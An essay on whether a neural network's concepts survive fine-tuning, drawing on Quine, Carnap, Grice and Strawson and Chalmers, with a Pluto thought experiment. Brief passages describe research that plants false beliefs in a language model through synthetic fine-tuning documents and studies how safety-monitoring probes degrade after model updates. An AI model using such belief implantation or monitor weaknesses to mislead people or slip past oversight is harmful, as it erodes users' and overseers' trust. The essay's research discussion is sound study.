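# Criteria for the persistence of concepts in neural networks across retraining

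## What would it mean for a concept to survive retraining?

Conceptual change happens when a word or a state of mind comes to express a different concept from the one it expressed before. Philosophers and historians of science study it in people, most often in scientists. It may also happen in artificial neural networks, because developers usually train a network further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. The network then answers some questions differently, which raises the question of whether its beliefs or its concepts have changed. A concept here is what a word or an internal state contributes to the content of a thought. For example, the concept *planet* contributes the same thing to the thoughts that Venus is a planet and that Neptune is one. Theories differ on what determines that contribution.

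Suppose a language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, has learned only from text written before 2006. When a user asks whether Pluto is a planet, it answers yes. Engineers make two copies and fine-tune each on different texts. Set A, used for the first copy, is a large collection of invented news reports and papers in which astronomers discover that Pluto never existed. In these texts, an instrument fault produced the moving dot on the photographs, and later observers repeated the mistake. Set B, used for the second copy, consists of textbooks and encyclopedia entries that adopt a new definition of "planet", much as the International Astronomical Union did in 2006. Under this definition, a planet must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Set B contains no news about Pluto, but the model's original training text already included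 the fact that Pluto travels through a belt of icy bodies, so Pluto does not meet the new definition.

Both copies now reject "Pluto is a planet". The A model seems to have changed a belief and kept its concept of a planet, since it rejects the sentence on the ground that Pluto does not exist. The B model seems to have changed its concept of a planet while keeping its beliefs about Pluto. It is hard to say what in the two models, if anything, makes these descriptions correct.

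Set A has real counterparts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that all assumed one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from a higher oven temperature for cakes to an inverse-cube law of gravity. The researchers then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim under argument, and whether its internal states for the claim resembled those for true statements. Plausible falsehoods often did well on all of these checks, but claims that flatly contradicted basic science were brittle. A story that eliminates Pluto is probably closer to the brittle kind, and a real model trained on Set A might say no in one setting and yes in another. The imaginary case assumes that the training took hold.

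### What fine-tuning changes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) describes how each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of the connections they arrive on, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's output closer to the desired output. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from the weights produced by the earlier training.

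No single weight in a neural network holds a fact. For example, according to ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, no part of the network stores the sentence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the network "knows" this only in the sense that its computations reliably produce "Paris". For the same reason, the two Pluto models have no separate entries for "Pluto" and "planet" that we could inspect to see which one the training changed.

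Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes a particular input. The weights stay fixed between training runs, while the activations change with every sentence. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, the activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together. Directions matter because of a widely used hypothesis. In the simple form given in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), each concept in play has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of those vectors. For a sentence about an icy planet, the sum would include a vector for *icy* and another for *planet*. Single units are a poorer guide to concepts because one unit often responds to several unrelated ones.

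Researchers often find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. For a planet probe, they would collect sentences about planets and sentences about other things, record the activation *x* for each at one layer, and fit a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w · x + b* is positive for the planet sentences and negative for the rest. The score depends only on how far *x* lies along *w*. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that an activation can move any distance at right angles to *w* without changing the score.

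### Credence and conditional credence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes credence as the numerical counterpart of belief. It is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, written cr(S) for a sentence S. Somebody who thinks there is one chance in four of rain today has a credence of 0.25 in "It will rain today". Conditional credence, written cr(S|E), is confidence in S on the supposition that E is true. Where cr(E) is above zero, the usual formula is

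cr(S|E) = cr(S and E) / cr(E).

Suppose a spectator has credence 0.25 that it will rain, 0.20 that it will rain and the match will be cancelled, and 0.03 that the match will be cancelled without rain. Her credence in cancellation is then 0.23, and her conditional credence in cancellation given rain is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. If it starts to rain and she learns nothing else, her credence in cancellation should rise from 0.23 to 0.8, while her conditional credence stays at 0.8.

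A belief can therefore change a lot while the conditional credence behind it stays the same, which makes stable conditional credence attractive as a mark of an unchanged concept. If we ask the two Pluto models to suppose that Pluto exists after all and is just as the old textbooks described it, the A model should go back to calling it a planet and the B model should not. But conditional credence can also change when the concept hasn't. If the spectator hears that the ground has a new roof, her credence in cancellation given rain will fall, though she still means the same thing by "cancelled". Anyone using conditional credence to test concepts therefore has to choose the suppositions carefully. They also need numbers from the model that can reasonably be treated as credences, such as the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word.

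### Vehicle, content and word

Researchers who look inside networks talk of "features" more often than concepts, but the word is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four internal objects it can refer to: a single neuron, a direction, an element of a dictionary learned by a second network, and a component of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) find a deeper ambiguity in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. "Feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. Below, "feature" means the property that a network is taken to represent, and a direction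 is one kind of vehicle for it.

In that vocabulary, "Did the concept of a planet survive in the B model?" can be a question about the vehicle, the content or the word. Someone who asks it may want to know whether the direction that a planet probe found in the original model still exists and still plays a part in the computation. They may also want to know whether whatever now occupies that role still represents planets in the old sense, or whether the word "planet", when the B model reads or writes it, expresses the same concept as before.

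The answers can differ. A whole set of directions might rotate during training while the later layers adjusted to match, and the network would then represent the same things with new vehicles. Or the old direction might stay where it was but stop responding to Pluto. That alone wouldn't show a change of content, because what a direction responds to depends on the model's beliefs as well as its concepts. The direction in the A model may well stop responding to Pluto too, and that model is supposed to have kept its concept.

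The B model may have moved the word "planet" to a new concept and still have the old one. It would need the old concept to understand an astronomy book from 1980, and it might express it as "planet in the traditional sense". If so, the concept survived retraining but lost its name. A test based only on which sentences the model accepts would wrongly count the concept as lost.

Theorists disagree about what determines a vehicle's content. Chalmers sorts the main principles into two groups. On the first view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so we identify its content by looking at the conditions in the world that it correlates with. On the second, content depends on use, meaning the further processing and behaviour that the state brings about. Many theorists now combine the two.

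### The same concept, or a similar one

Votsis uses "planet" as an example of how concepts change in science. For ancient astronomers the planets were Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Moon and the Sun, because they all wander against the fixed stars. Later astronomers removed the Moon and the Sun and added the Earth, Uranus and Neptune. Votsis does not count the modern concept as new, since it is continuous with the old one in ways that matter. But this continuity is a form of similarity, which is weaker than identity.

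Similarity comes in degrees, so small changes can add up. Over twenty rounds of fine-tuning, each version of a model may have a concept of a planet very similar to the previous version's, while the twentieth version's concept is quite unlike the first's. Identity is all-or-nothing and carries across any number of steps. If the original model and the A model have the same concept, and the A model's concept differs from the B model's, then the original's must also differ from the B model's. Identity also rules out branching. In Votsis's account, physicists replaced the classical concept of mass with rest mass and relativistic mass. Each may resemble the classical concept, but they differ from each other, so they cannot both be identical to it.

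For many purposes, similarity between concepts is enough. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, observe that scholars can study how a scientific concept behaves without settling what determines its identity, and that variation among scientists working at the same time often shades into change over the decades. Identity matters when we want to know whether two speakers disagree. The A model's "no" contradicts the original model's "yes", so one of them must be wrong. But if the B model's word expresses a different concept, its "no" and the original model's "yes" can both be true.

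Measuring the similarity between two vehicles, the structures in a network that carry content, does not settle whether a concept has survived retraining. If a direction rotates by 30 degrees, its cosine similarity with the old direction is 0.87, where 1 means no change of direction. This score measures geometry and does not imply that the content is 87 per cent the same, or even that it has changed.

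### Why the answer matters in practice

Developers now use probes to watch for harmful requests and other problems in models that serve the public. A probe depends on the activations of the model it was made for. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that engineers may have to collect labelled activations again for a new model, choose a layer, and fit and validate another probe. Reusing the old probe takes less work, so it is tempting. It is also tempting to reuse the labels that researchers attach to features extracted with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into many candidate features.

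Two studies tested whether old probes still work on updated models, and their overall results differ. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. After common kinds of light fine-tuning, frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC in more than 40 per cent of the cases tested. Over all updates, the figure was 57 per cent for probes that detect personal information and 8 per cent for probes of refusal. Duan's refusal probes used XSTest, the same collection of prompts on which Tsatsos trained, so the two studies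 agree fairly well where they overlap.

Fresh probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the distinction was usually still there but its direction had moved. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept has gone. If a probe still works, that is also weak evidence that the concept has survived, because the probe's label may have been wrong from the start. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's original probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of the harmless requests that merely sounded alarming. The probes responded to the appearance of harm as well as to harm, and a probe that transfers perfectly will still make this error.

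Researchers also reuse probes for belief itself after retraining. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones on an unmodified model, then applied them to fine-tuned versions. If such a probe worked as intended on the two Pluto models, it would classify "Pluto is a planet" as false in both. Both readings would be correct, but they would not show how the models differ. The sentence still expresses its original thought in the A model, which now treats that thought as false, but it may express a different thought in the B model.

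### Whether networks have concepts at all

All this assumes that networks have concepts, which many people doubt. Chalmers lists some of their reasons, such as that beliefs may require consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that networks have none of these. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions. Some experiments suggest that networks do have concepts. In one that Chalmers discusses, researchers found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active mainly for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The direction therefore seems to have both the causes and the effects expected of a vehicle for that concept. But other bridges could also activate it, so it may represent something broader than the Golden Gate Bridge.

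Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of generalized attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and we can say this without supposing that it thinks. This section likewise assumes only that some internal states of a language model carry content, at least in the sense that a thermostat's do, and that the probabilities the model gives to sentences can stand in for credences until there is reason to think they cannot. The assumption does not require a model's concepts to match human ones, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that they do not always match. A model might group the bodies of the solar system in a way no astronomer would recognise, and one could still ask whether it grouped them that way before and after fine-tuning. Even under this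 assumption, it remains open whether A really changed a belief and B a concept, since the American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that anyone can distinguish the two, for people or for anything else.

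## Why did Quine doubt that change of meaning can be told from change of belief?

Quine gave two arguments for this doubt, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he started from how people revise their beliefs when a prediction fails, and concluded that there is no boundary between sentences that are true because of what they mean and sentences that are true because of the facts. In *Word and Object* (1960) and "Ontological Relativity" (1968), he started from translation, and concluded that everything a speaker says or would say can leave open what her words mean, and that no further fact settles it.

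### Truth by meaning

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, as "No bachelor is married" seems to be. The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "There are brick houses on Elm Street", depends on the facts. If this distinction is sound, it gives at least one clear sign of conceptual change. No discovery about bachelors could make "No bachelor is married" false, so a person who comes to reject it must be using one of the words in a new sense.

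Quine spends most of the 1951 paper asking whether anyone can explain "analytic" without circularity. We can turn "No bachelor is married" into the logical truth "No unmarried man is married" by replacing "bachelor" with a synonym, so synonymy would explain analyticity. But it is hard to say what makes two expressions synonymous. A dictionary only reports synonymies already found in people's usage. Two expressions can also apply to the same things without being synonymous, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may do. We could require that the expressions *necessarily* apply to the same things, but Quine thought "necessarily" makes sense here only to someone who already understands "analytic".

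Many philosophers have found this part of the paper unconvincing. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, notes that similar circles seem to arise for causation, freedom, value and existence. He attributes the influence of "Two Dogmas" largely to its short last section, on revision.

### Why a failed prediction refutes no single sentence

Quine argues that we cannot break the circle by looking at which sentences people would give up. The proposed test is that an analytic sentence should hold whatever happens, while some possible experience should force us to abandon a synthetic one. According to Quine, no experience forces us to abandon a particular synthetic sentence, because we can hold any statement true come what may if we make drastic enough adjustments elsewhere in our beliefs. He adds that "no statement is immune to revision", which would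 include the sentences we call analytic.

Both claims rest on a point about scientific testing that the French physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. A hypothesis usually implies nothing observable without other assumptions. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, illustrates this with mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pinkish crystal and call it litholite. One mineralogist's hypothesis about its chemical composition, combined with accepted chemistry, implies that litholite will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. They heat a piece and smell nothing.

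The mineralogists have derived the predicted result *O* from the hypothesis *H* together with the other assumptions *A₁* to *Aₙ*. When *O* turns out false, they can deduce that at least one of *H*, *A₁*, …, *Aₙ* is false, but not which one. They could reject the hypothesis, but they could also reject a piece of background chemistry or decide that the thermometer is broken.

When scientists choose which beliefs to give up, Quine thinks they try to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep the resulting theory simple. Almost every branch of science uses mathematics, so dropping a mathematical law would cause trouble everywhere, and scientists give up something else instead. He suggests that mathematics looks necessary because of this policy. A sentence that seems true by meaning may then just be one that would be very disruptive to drop, and how disruptive it would be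 is a matter of degree.

Quine took one example from logic. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This looks like a change in what "or" and "not" mean, while the replacement of Ptolemy's astronomy by Kepler's looks like a change of belief about the heavens. Quine asks what difference in principle there is between the two changes, implying that there is none.

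### How much holism the argument needs

Many philosophers find holism, the view that experience tests whole groups of sentences and never one alone, too radical to accept. Topey argues in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms* that they have misread Quine, usually by taking his two claims to be about what it is rational to believe. On one version of this reading, any evidence leaves us rationally free to accept or reject any sentence, but Quine remarks in the same paper that it would be a scientific error to believe in Homer's gods. On another version, for every sentence there is some evidence that would oblige us to reject it, which contradicts his claim that we can hold on to any statement come what may.

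Topey proposes that the two claims are about consistency. On this reading, we can keep or drop any sentence without contradicting experience if we give up enough others, however foolish that would be. Quine and J. S. Ullian later wrote that saving a hypothesis in this way sometimes "requires madness". Quine also told a critic that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. Topey counts this as an advantage, because an argument with a trivial premise is hard to resist.

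The reading fits Quine's later work very well, since in 1992 he described moderate holism as an obvious correction to a naive picture of science. It fits the early paper less well, because there he wrote that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science, a much stronger claim than Duhem's point about refutation. Still, the argument about revision needs only the moderate claim, so objections to the stronger one do little to weaken it.

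Modest holism doesn't by itself rule out analytic sentences. A defender can say that we can consistently give up an analytic sentence only by changing its meaning, and Duhem's point doesn't refute this. Topey therefore thinks the argument depends on the earlier part of the paper. If nobody has explained sameness of meaning, nobody has explained change of meaning either, and the defender isn't entitled to appeal to it.

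### Two ways of giving up a sentence

Grice and Strawson (1956) grant in *In Defense of a Dogma* that we might give up any sentence, but they distinguish two ways of doing so. We may admit that what we said was false, or we may change or drop one of the concepts we used to say it. Chalmers illustrates the second with a case in which "bachelor" comes to mean a sociable man. People would then stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried" without having learned anything surprising about unmarried men. On this account, an analytic sentence is one that nobody can rationally reject while its meaning stays the same.

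Grice and Strawson's distinction is the one we wanted to draw between the two Pluto models. The A model gives up "Pluto is a planet" in the first way, and the B model gives it up in the second.

Grice and Strawson compare two strange remarks to show that such a distinction exists. A man says that his neighbour's three-year-old child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We understand the remark but don't believe it, though if the child came in and explained the theory correctly, we would have to admit that it was true. Another man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. We don't understand this remark, so we don't know what to expect him to show us. Whatever he shows us, the most we would say is that we now see what he meant.

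This test gives sensible results for Pluto. An astronomer in 1990 who heard that Pluto did not exist would have been incredulous, though enough evidence of faulty instruments might have convinced her. If she had heard that Pluto was just as the textbooks described but was not a planet, she would probably have asked what the speaker meant by "planet". Once she heard the new definition, she could have said that she understood. But the test depends on her own sense of whether she has understood, so it assumes much of what Quine wanted explained.

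Grice and Strawson think Quine demanded too much. He seemed to require a strict definition of "analytic" that used none of the related terms, and few important words have such a definition. They add that if it makes no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, it also makes no sense to ask what either one means, because two sentences mean the same when every correct answer to that question about one is also correct about the other.

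Grice and Strawson also offer a definition of synonymy, but only to show that Quine's holism leaves room for one. Two statements would be synonymous if and only if, given the same assumptions about the truth of other statements, the same experiences confirmed or disconfirmed both to the same degree. This definition is hard to apply to one sentence at two times, because the assumptions must also have kept their meaning in between.

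They concede that in science it may sometimes be pointless to ask whether people have changed a concept or an opinion, and this concession matters for "planet". The discovery of black swans may have been such a case. Quine observes that a black swan refutes "All swans are white" only if we decide to call it a swan, and that earlier use of the word may not have settled whether to do so. He thinks people called it a swan because this gave the smoother terminology. We can say they corrected a belief about swans or made a vague word more precise, and neither description is clearly better.

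Chalmers sees two replies that Quine could make to Grice and Strawson. Quine could repeat that "meaning" is as obscure as "analytic", but this would persuade only readers already convinced by his earlier sections. A better reply would be to demand a principled way of telling conceptual change from change of belief, and to argue that the supposed cases of each shade into one another. Chalmers finds at most a hint of this demand in Quine's text. He doesn't think Grice and Strawson must define the distinction without relying on the notion of meaning, but he thinks they would be in an awkward position if they said nothing more about it. He tries to meet the demand with a criterion based on conditional credence, which develops an idea suggested to him by Carnap's work.

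### "Gavagai"

Quine's argument from translation would still hold even if we had a good account of analytic sentences. He asks us to imagine a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives and no interpreters. Her only evidence is what they say and what is happening around them when they say it.

A rabbit runs past and one of the speakers says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this is a one-word sentence meaning roughly "Look, a rabbit". She tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" herself, both when a rabbit is in view and when none is, and watching for what she takes to be signs of agreement or disagreement. If people agree in the first case and disagree in the second, her translation of the whole sentence is as secure as any she will get.

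It is less clear what "gavagai" refers to when she treats it as a term inside longer sentences. It could refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of a rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, since all three are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing does not settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at some of its parts and at its present stage.

She might point first to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole animal, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask this, she must already have translated "is the same as". Suppose the expression she used really means "is part of the same rabbit as". Then the answer would be yes even if "gavagai" referred to parts. She can similarly adjust her translations of plurals, numerals and pronouns, so each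 further question about counting or identity raises the same problem.

Quine later pointed out that this example shows only that reference is indeterminate, because both interpretations of the word "gavagai" lead to the same translation of the sentence "Gavagai". His more controversial thesis is about whole sentences. To translate sentences that do not report what is in view, the linguist divides them into words, matches these with English words, and works out a grammar. Much of this is guesswork. Quine claims that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do or would do, even though some translations in one would be unacceptable by the standards of the other. Both manuals would be correct, and there would be no real meaning that only one of them captured.

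Quine's case for this is suggestive but not a proof. A translator has to balance considerations that have no common measure, such as how many strange beliefs to attribute to the speakers in order to keep their grammar simple. Quine sees little reason to expect two translators to strike the same balance. He admits there is no real example, since nobody is likely to translate the same unknown language successfully from scratch twice. He thinks Edwin Levy's artificial example, which involves measurement in unusual geometries, is plausible. He is less happy with Gerald Massey's, which reverses affirmation and denial throughout a language, because it treats the sentences people volunteer as things they deny.

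### A permutation of three objects

The indeterminacy of reference does have a proof, which uses what Quine calls a proxy function. This is a rule that pairs each object with exactly one proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy. One of his examples pairs each body with the rest of the universe. "Tabitha", the name of a cat, then refers to everything except the cat.

Suppose, for example, that the only objects are the Sun, Venus and Pluto, and that "planet" has its old sense. Let the proxy function *f* send the Sun to Venus, Venus to Pluto, and Pluto to the Sun. We now reinterpret every name to refer to the proxy of its old referent, and every predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it used to apply to.

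| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | Venus |
| "Venus" | Venus | Pluto |
| "Pluto" | Pluto | the Sun |
| "is a planet" | Venus and Pluto | Pluto and the Sun |
| "is a star" | the Sun | Venus |
| "orbits" | Venus orbits the Sun; Pluto orbits the Sun | Pluto is paired with Venus; the Sun is paired with Venus |

On the permuted interpretation, "Pluto" refers to the Sun, and the Sun is one of the two things to which "is a planet" now applies, so "Pluto is a planet" is still true. "The Sun is a planet" is still false, because "the Sun" refers to Venus and "is a planet" no longer applies to Venus. "Venus orbits the Sun" is still true, because "Venus" refers to Pluto and "orbits" now applies to Pluto and Venus, in that order.

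The same holds for every sentence built from these words and the usual logical vocabulary. If *a* names the object *x*, the sentence "*a* is *P*" was true when *P* applied to *x*. It is now true when *f(x)* is among the proxies of the things that *P* applied to. These conditions are equivalent because no two objects have the same proxy. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth-values of the sentences they join, so sentences formed with them also keep their truth-values. Sentences formed with "every" and "some" do too, because the proxies of the three objects are those same three objects. "Every planet orbits the Sun" and "There are exactly two planets" are therefore true under both interpretations.

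The two interpretations would also still match if astronomers discovered something new. On the permuted interpretation, "is a planet" means "is the proxy of a planet". If Pluto turned out to be a star, its proxy would not be the proxy of a planet, so "Pluto is a planet" would be false on both interpretations. Quine concludes that sentences keep their connections with experience and with each other even when the objects they are about change completely.

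### One speaker at two times

Quine says that the argument also applies within a single language. Given two rival manuals for translating between English and the unknown language, we could translate an English sentence out by one manual and back by the other, and get an odd translation of English into English. Similarly, we can treat one person's words in 2000 and in 2010 as belonging to two languages that sound alike, and ask how to translate the first into the second.

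An astronomer might accept "Pluto is a planet" in 2000 and reject it in 2010. The simplest translation manual translates each of her old words by the same word today, which implies that she has changed her mind. Another translates her old word "planet" as "planet or dwarf planet", using the name that astronomers now give to bodies like Pluto. This manual implies that she still believes what she believed in 2000 but expresses it differently. The second manual seems better, because the first implies that in 2000 she believed Pluto had cleared its neighbourhood, although she knew about the icy bodies around it. Quine could agree, because he allows translators to prefer manuals that attribute sensible beliefs to speakers. But he denies that any further fact makes the preferred manual the true one. If the advantages of two manuals were evenly balanced, we could therefore choose whether to say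 that her belief or her concept had changed.

Quine comes close to saying this about the word "existence". Physics might someday change so much that the old notion of existence no longer applied, and physicists might use the same word for a related notion. We could then say either that they had learned something new about existence or that they had replaced the notion, and Quine thinks the choice would be a question of terminology.

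Proxy functions raise a different problem. Suppose the astronomer accepts all the same sentences in 2010 as in 2000, and would respond the same way to any new evidence. Her behaviour fits the natural view that her concepts have not changed, but it fits equally well a translation manual on which "Pluto" referred to Pluto in 2000 and to the Sun in 2010, with compensating changes in all her other words. Testing which sentences she would accept under which suppositions cannot rule this manual out.

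Quine's response for a speaker's present language is to take the words at face value, so that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. We could extend this policy to the astronomer's earlier words, but we would then be deciding for ourselves to treat "Pluto" as having kept its reference. Permuted interpretations are available for every speaker, though, whether or not she has changed her mind, so they give no reason to describe the A model and the B model differently. If we adopt one scheme of reference for both, we can still ask whether "planet" has changed relative to it. Indeterminacy at the level of whole sentences is the greater threat, because it could leave even that question without an answer.

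### Is translation worse off than physics?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine's problem was not special to meaning, because in every science more than one theory can fit the evidence. He argued that linguists have no more reason to deny that there are facts about meaning than physicists have to deny that there are facts about particles.

Quine replies that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to this ordinary problem. He illustrates the ordinary problem with an example from Henri Poincaré, in which two theories can fit every possible observation. In one, space is infinite and contains rigid bodies. In the other, space is finite and spherical, and bodies shrink as they move away from the centre. Choosing one of these theories, along with a theory of everything else in nature, would settle all of the speakers' dispositions to speak and act, but both translation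 manuals would still fit those dispositions. Quine is willing to believe that physical reality goes beyond anything humans could detect, but he holds that a translation manual can be right or wrong only about dispositions to observable behaviour.

The disagreement depends on this last claim. Quine defends it by pointing out that each of us learned language by observing other people's behaviour and having them correct ours. He compares speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outer shape, although their twigs and branches grow quite differently inside. He concedes that his thesis about translation follows from this behaviourist view of language. Chomsky's supporters can answer that a child who learns from behaviour may still acquire something richer, because the child's mind supplies some of the structure. If facts about that structure help to determine meaning, two manuals that fit all the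 behaviour may not be equally correct. In a neural network, such facts would include every weight and activation, but we would need a further argument to show that they determine what the network's words refer to.

### Predicates and natural referents

The British philosopher Gareth Evans tried to remove some of the indeterminacy by looking more closely at how predicates combine. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), he argued that a theory of meaning should explain how the parts of a sentence contribute to the conditions under which speakers accept the whole, and not merely match sentences with translations.

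Suppose that people agree to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. We would expect this if "gavagai" refers to rabbits. If it refers to undetached rabbit parts, they should agree in the second case too, because the foot is a white gavagai. We could keep the rabbit-parts interpretation by supposing that their word for "white" applies to a part only when the whole rabbit is white. But they may also agree to "white foot" when they see the brown rabbit, and there the word has to apply to the foot itself. We would then need two senses of "white", and our only reason for adding the second would be to keep an odd interpretation of "gavagai".

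This is a good reason to reject rabbit parts as an interpretation. It is less effective against proxy functions, which change all the predicates together. In the example with three objects, the permuted "planet" combines with the permuted "orbits" just as the ordinary ones combine, and no word needs a second sense. A follower of Evans could still object that the proxies explain nothing. To explain why people use "Pluto" as they do, we have to mention Pluto, and we mention the Sun only because we chose it as Pluto's proxy.

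David Lewis, an American philosopher, developed a similar objection into a general theory in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. On his view, when several interpretations fit a speaker's use of her words equally well, the correct one assigns the most natural referents. Rabbits are a much more natural group than portions of the universe that each lack one rabbit. If Lewis is right, "rabbit" refers to rabbits even though the other interpretation preserves the truth-value of every sentence.

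A remark in *Pursuit of Truth* suggests how Quine would have answered Lewis. Quine says that bodies were the first objects people recognised, because of our innate standards of similarity. He thought it would be gratuitous to exchange bodies for proxies, and wanted to show only that we could. So he can accept Lewis's preference for rabbits and explain it by the way humans perceive things, but he would reject the further claim that naturalness makes one interpretation correct. Lewis can reply that our words need some such fact if they are to refer to anything in particular. This is a strong reply for anyone who is sure that our words do so, but Quine was willing to give up that assumption.

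Lewis's theory also helps less with "planet" than with "rabbit". The old and new definitions both pick out fairly natural groups of bodies, and astronomers can reasonably disagree about which group is more natural. If naturalness could outweigh a change in use, "planet" might have kept its old referent after everyone adopted the new definition.

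## How is sameness of concept defined by conditional credence?

Chalmers has proposed two criteria for conceptual change. Both build on a test of meaning by Rudolf Carnap, Quine's main target in "Two Dogmas". Carnap wanted to show that a linguist can discover by observation what a word means to a speaker, as well as which things the speaker applies it to. Chalmers used the test to compare one speaker at two times, fixed several weaknesses in it, and restated it in terms of conditional credence.

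### Carnap's test

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagines a linguist who studies the German of one man, Karl. She can work out the extension of "Pferd", the set of things the word applies to, by noting which animals Karl calls "Pferd". Suppose she translates the word as "horse", while a colleague translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, the two translations have the same extension, so nothing Karl says about actual animals can favour either. Carnap took Quine to hold that no fact settles which translation is right, and that the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

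Carnap replied that the linguist can also ask about possible cases. She can describe a horse-like animal with one horn in the middle of its forehead and ask Karl whether he would call it a "Pferd". If he says yes, this supports "horse or unicorn" as the meaning, and if he says no, it supports "horse". Karl doesn't have to believe that such animals exist, or even that the laws of nature allow them. People answer similar questions whenever they discuss plans or fairy tales. Carnap notes that if Karl were too literal-minded to answer, the linguist could falsely tell him that she had seen such an animal.

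Carnap also gave an example against the view that only extensions are matters of fact. The German words "Einhorn" (unicorn) and "Kobold" (goblin) have the same extension because both apply to nothing. If that view were right, a dictionary that swapped their translations would be as faithful to German speech as the usual ones. Carnap doubted that any linguist would accept such a dictionary.

A word's intension is the range of possible kinds of thing to which a speaker would apply it. Chalmers defines it more formally as a function from each possible case to whatever the word applies to in that case. The intension of a sentence is a function from cases to truth-values. These functions may have no value for some cases. In Carnap's example, Karl can easily decide which living animals are "Menschen" (human beings), but he may have no answer about a creature halfway between a human and a lion,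 because he has never needed one. Carnap calls this intensional vagueness and thinks it shows that Karl doesn't fully understand the word.

*Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* extends Carnap's test to change over time, which Carnap did not discuss. We describe the same cases to Karl in two different years. If he would apply "Pferd" to some case in one year but not in the other, the word's intension has changed, and on this account it now expresses a different concept.

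Chalmers illustrates this with Fred, who asserts at time t₁ that all bachelors are untidy. At t₂, Fred meets a tidy unmarried man of 25. He keeps his generalisation by denying that the man is a bachelor, because he says bachelors must be over 30. To find out whether Fred's concept of a bachelor has changed, we ask what he would have said at t₁ if someone had described such a man to him. If he would already have said that the man was not a bachelor, his later judgment is prefigured, which means that his earlier dispositions contained it, and he had an unusual concept of a bachelor all along. If he would have called the man a bachelor, his later judgment is postfigured, and by Carnap's test his concept has changed.

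### Repairs to the test

What people say is an imperfect guide to their concepts. Chalmers gives the example of someone who adds badly and judges that 36 + 27 = 73, whatever possible case we describe to her. On Carnap's account, the sentence would be analytic for her even though it is false. Chalmers therefore considers what a subject would say if she reasoned ideally. The test then no longer relies only on observable behaviour. It also assumes there are facts about how people should reason, which a determined follower of Quine could deny. Chalmers accepts this. He thinks we have some grasp of good reasoning before we have a theory of meaning, so we can use it to help explain meaning.

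How we ask the question also matters. Water is H₂O, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it would still have been H₂O if the oceans and lakes had contained a different liquid, XYZ, so XYZ would not have been water. Somebody who knows no chemistry can't work this out by reasoning alone. Chalmers therefore asks her to consider the case as actual, which means supposing that the oceans and lakes really do contain XYZ, and to say whether water is then XYZ. She can answer yes without knowing any chemistry. Philosophers call the function that captures answers of this kind the primary intension, which is what "intension" means from here on.

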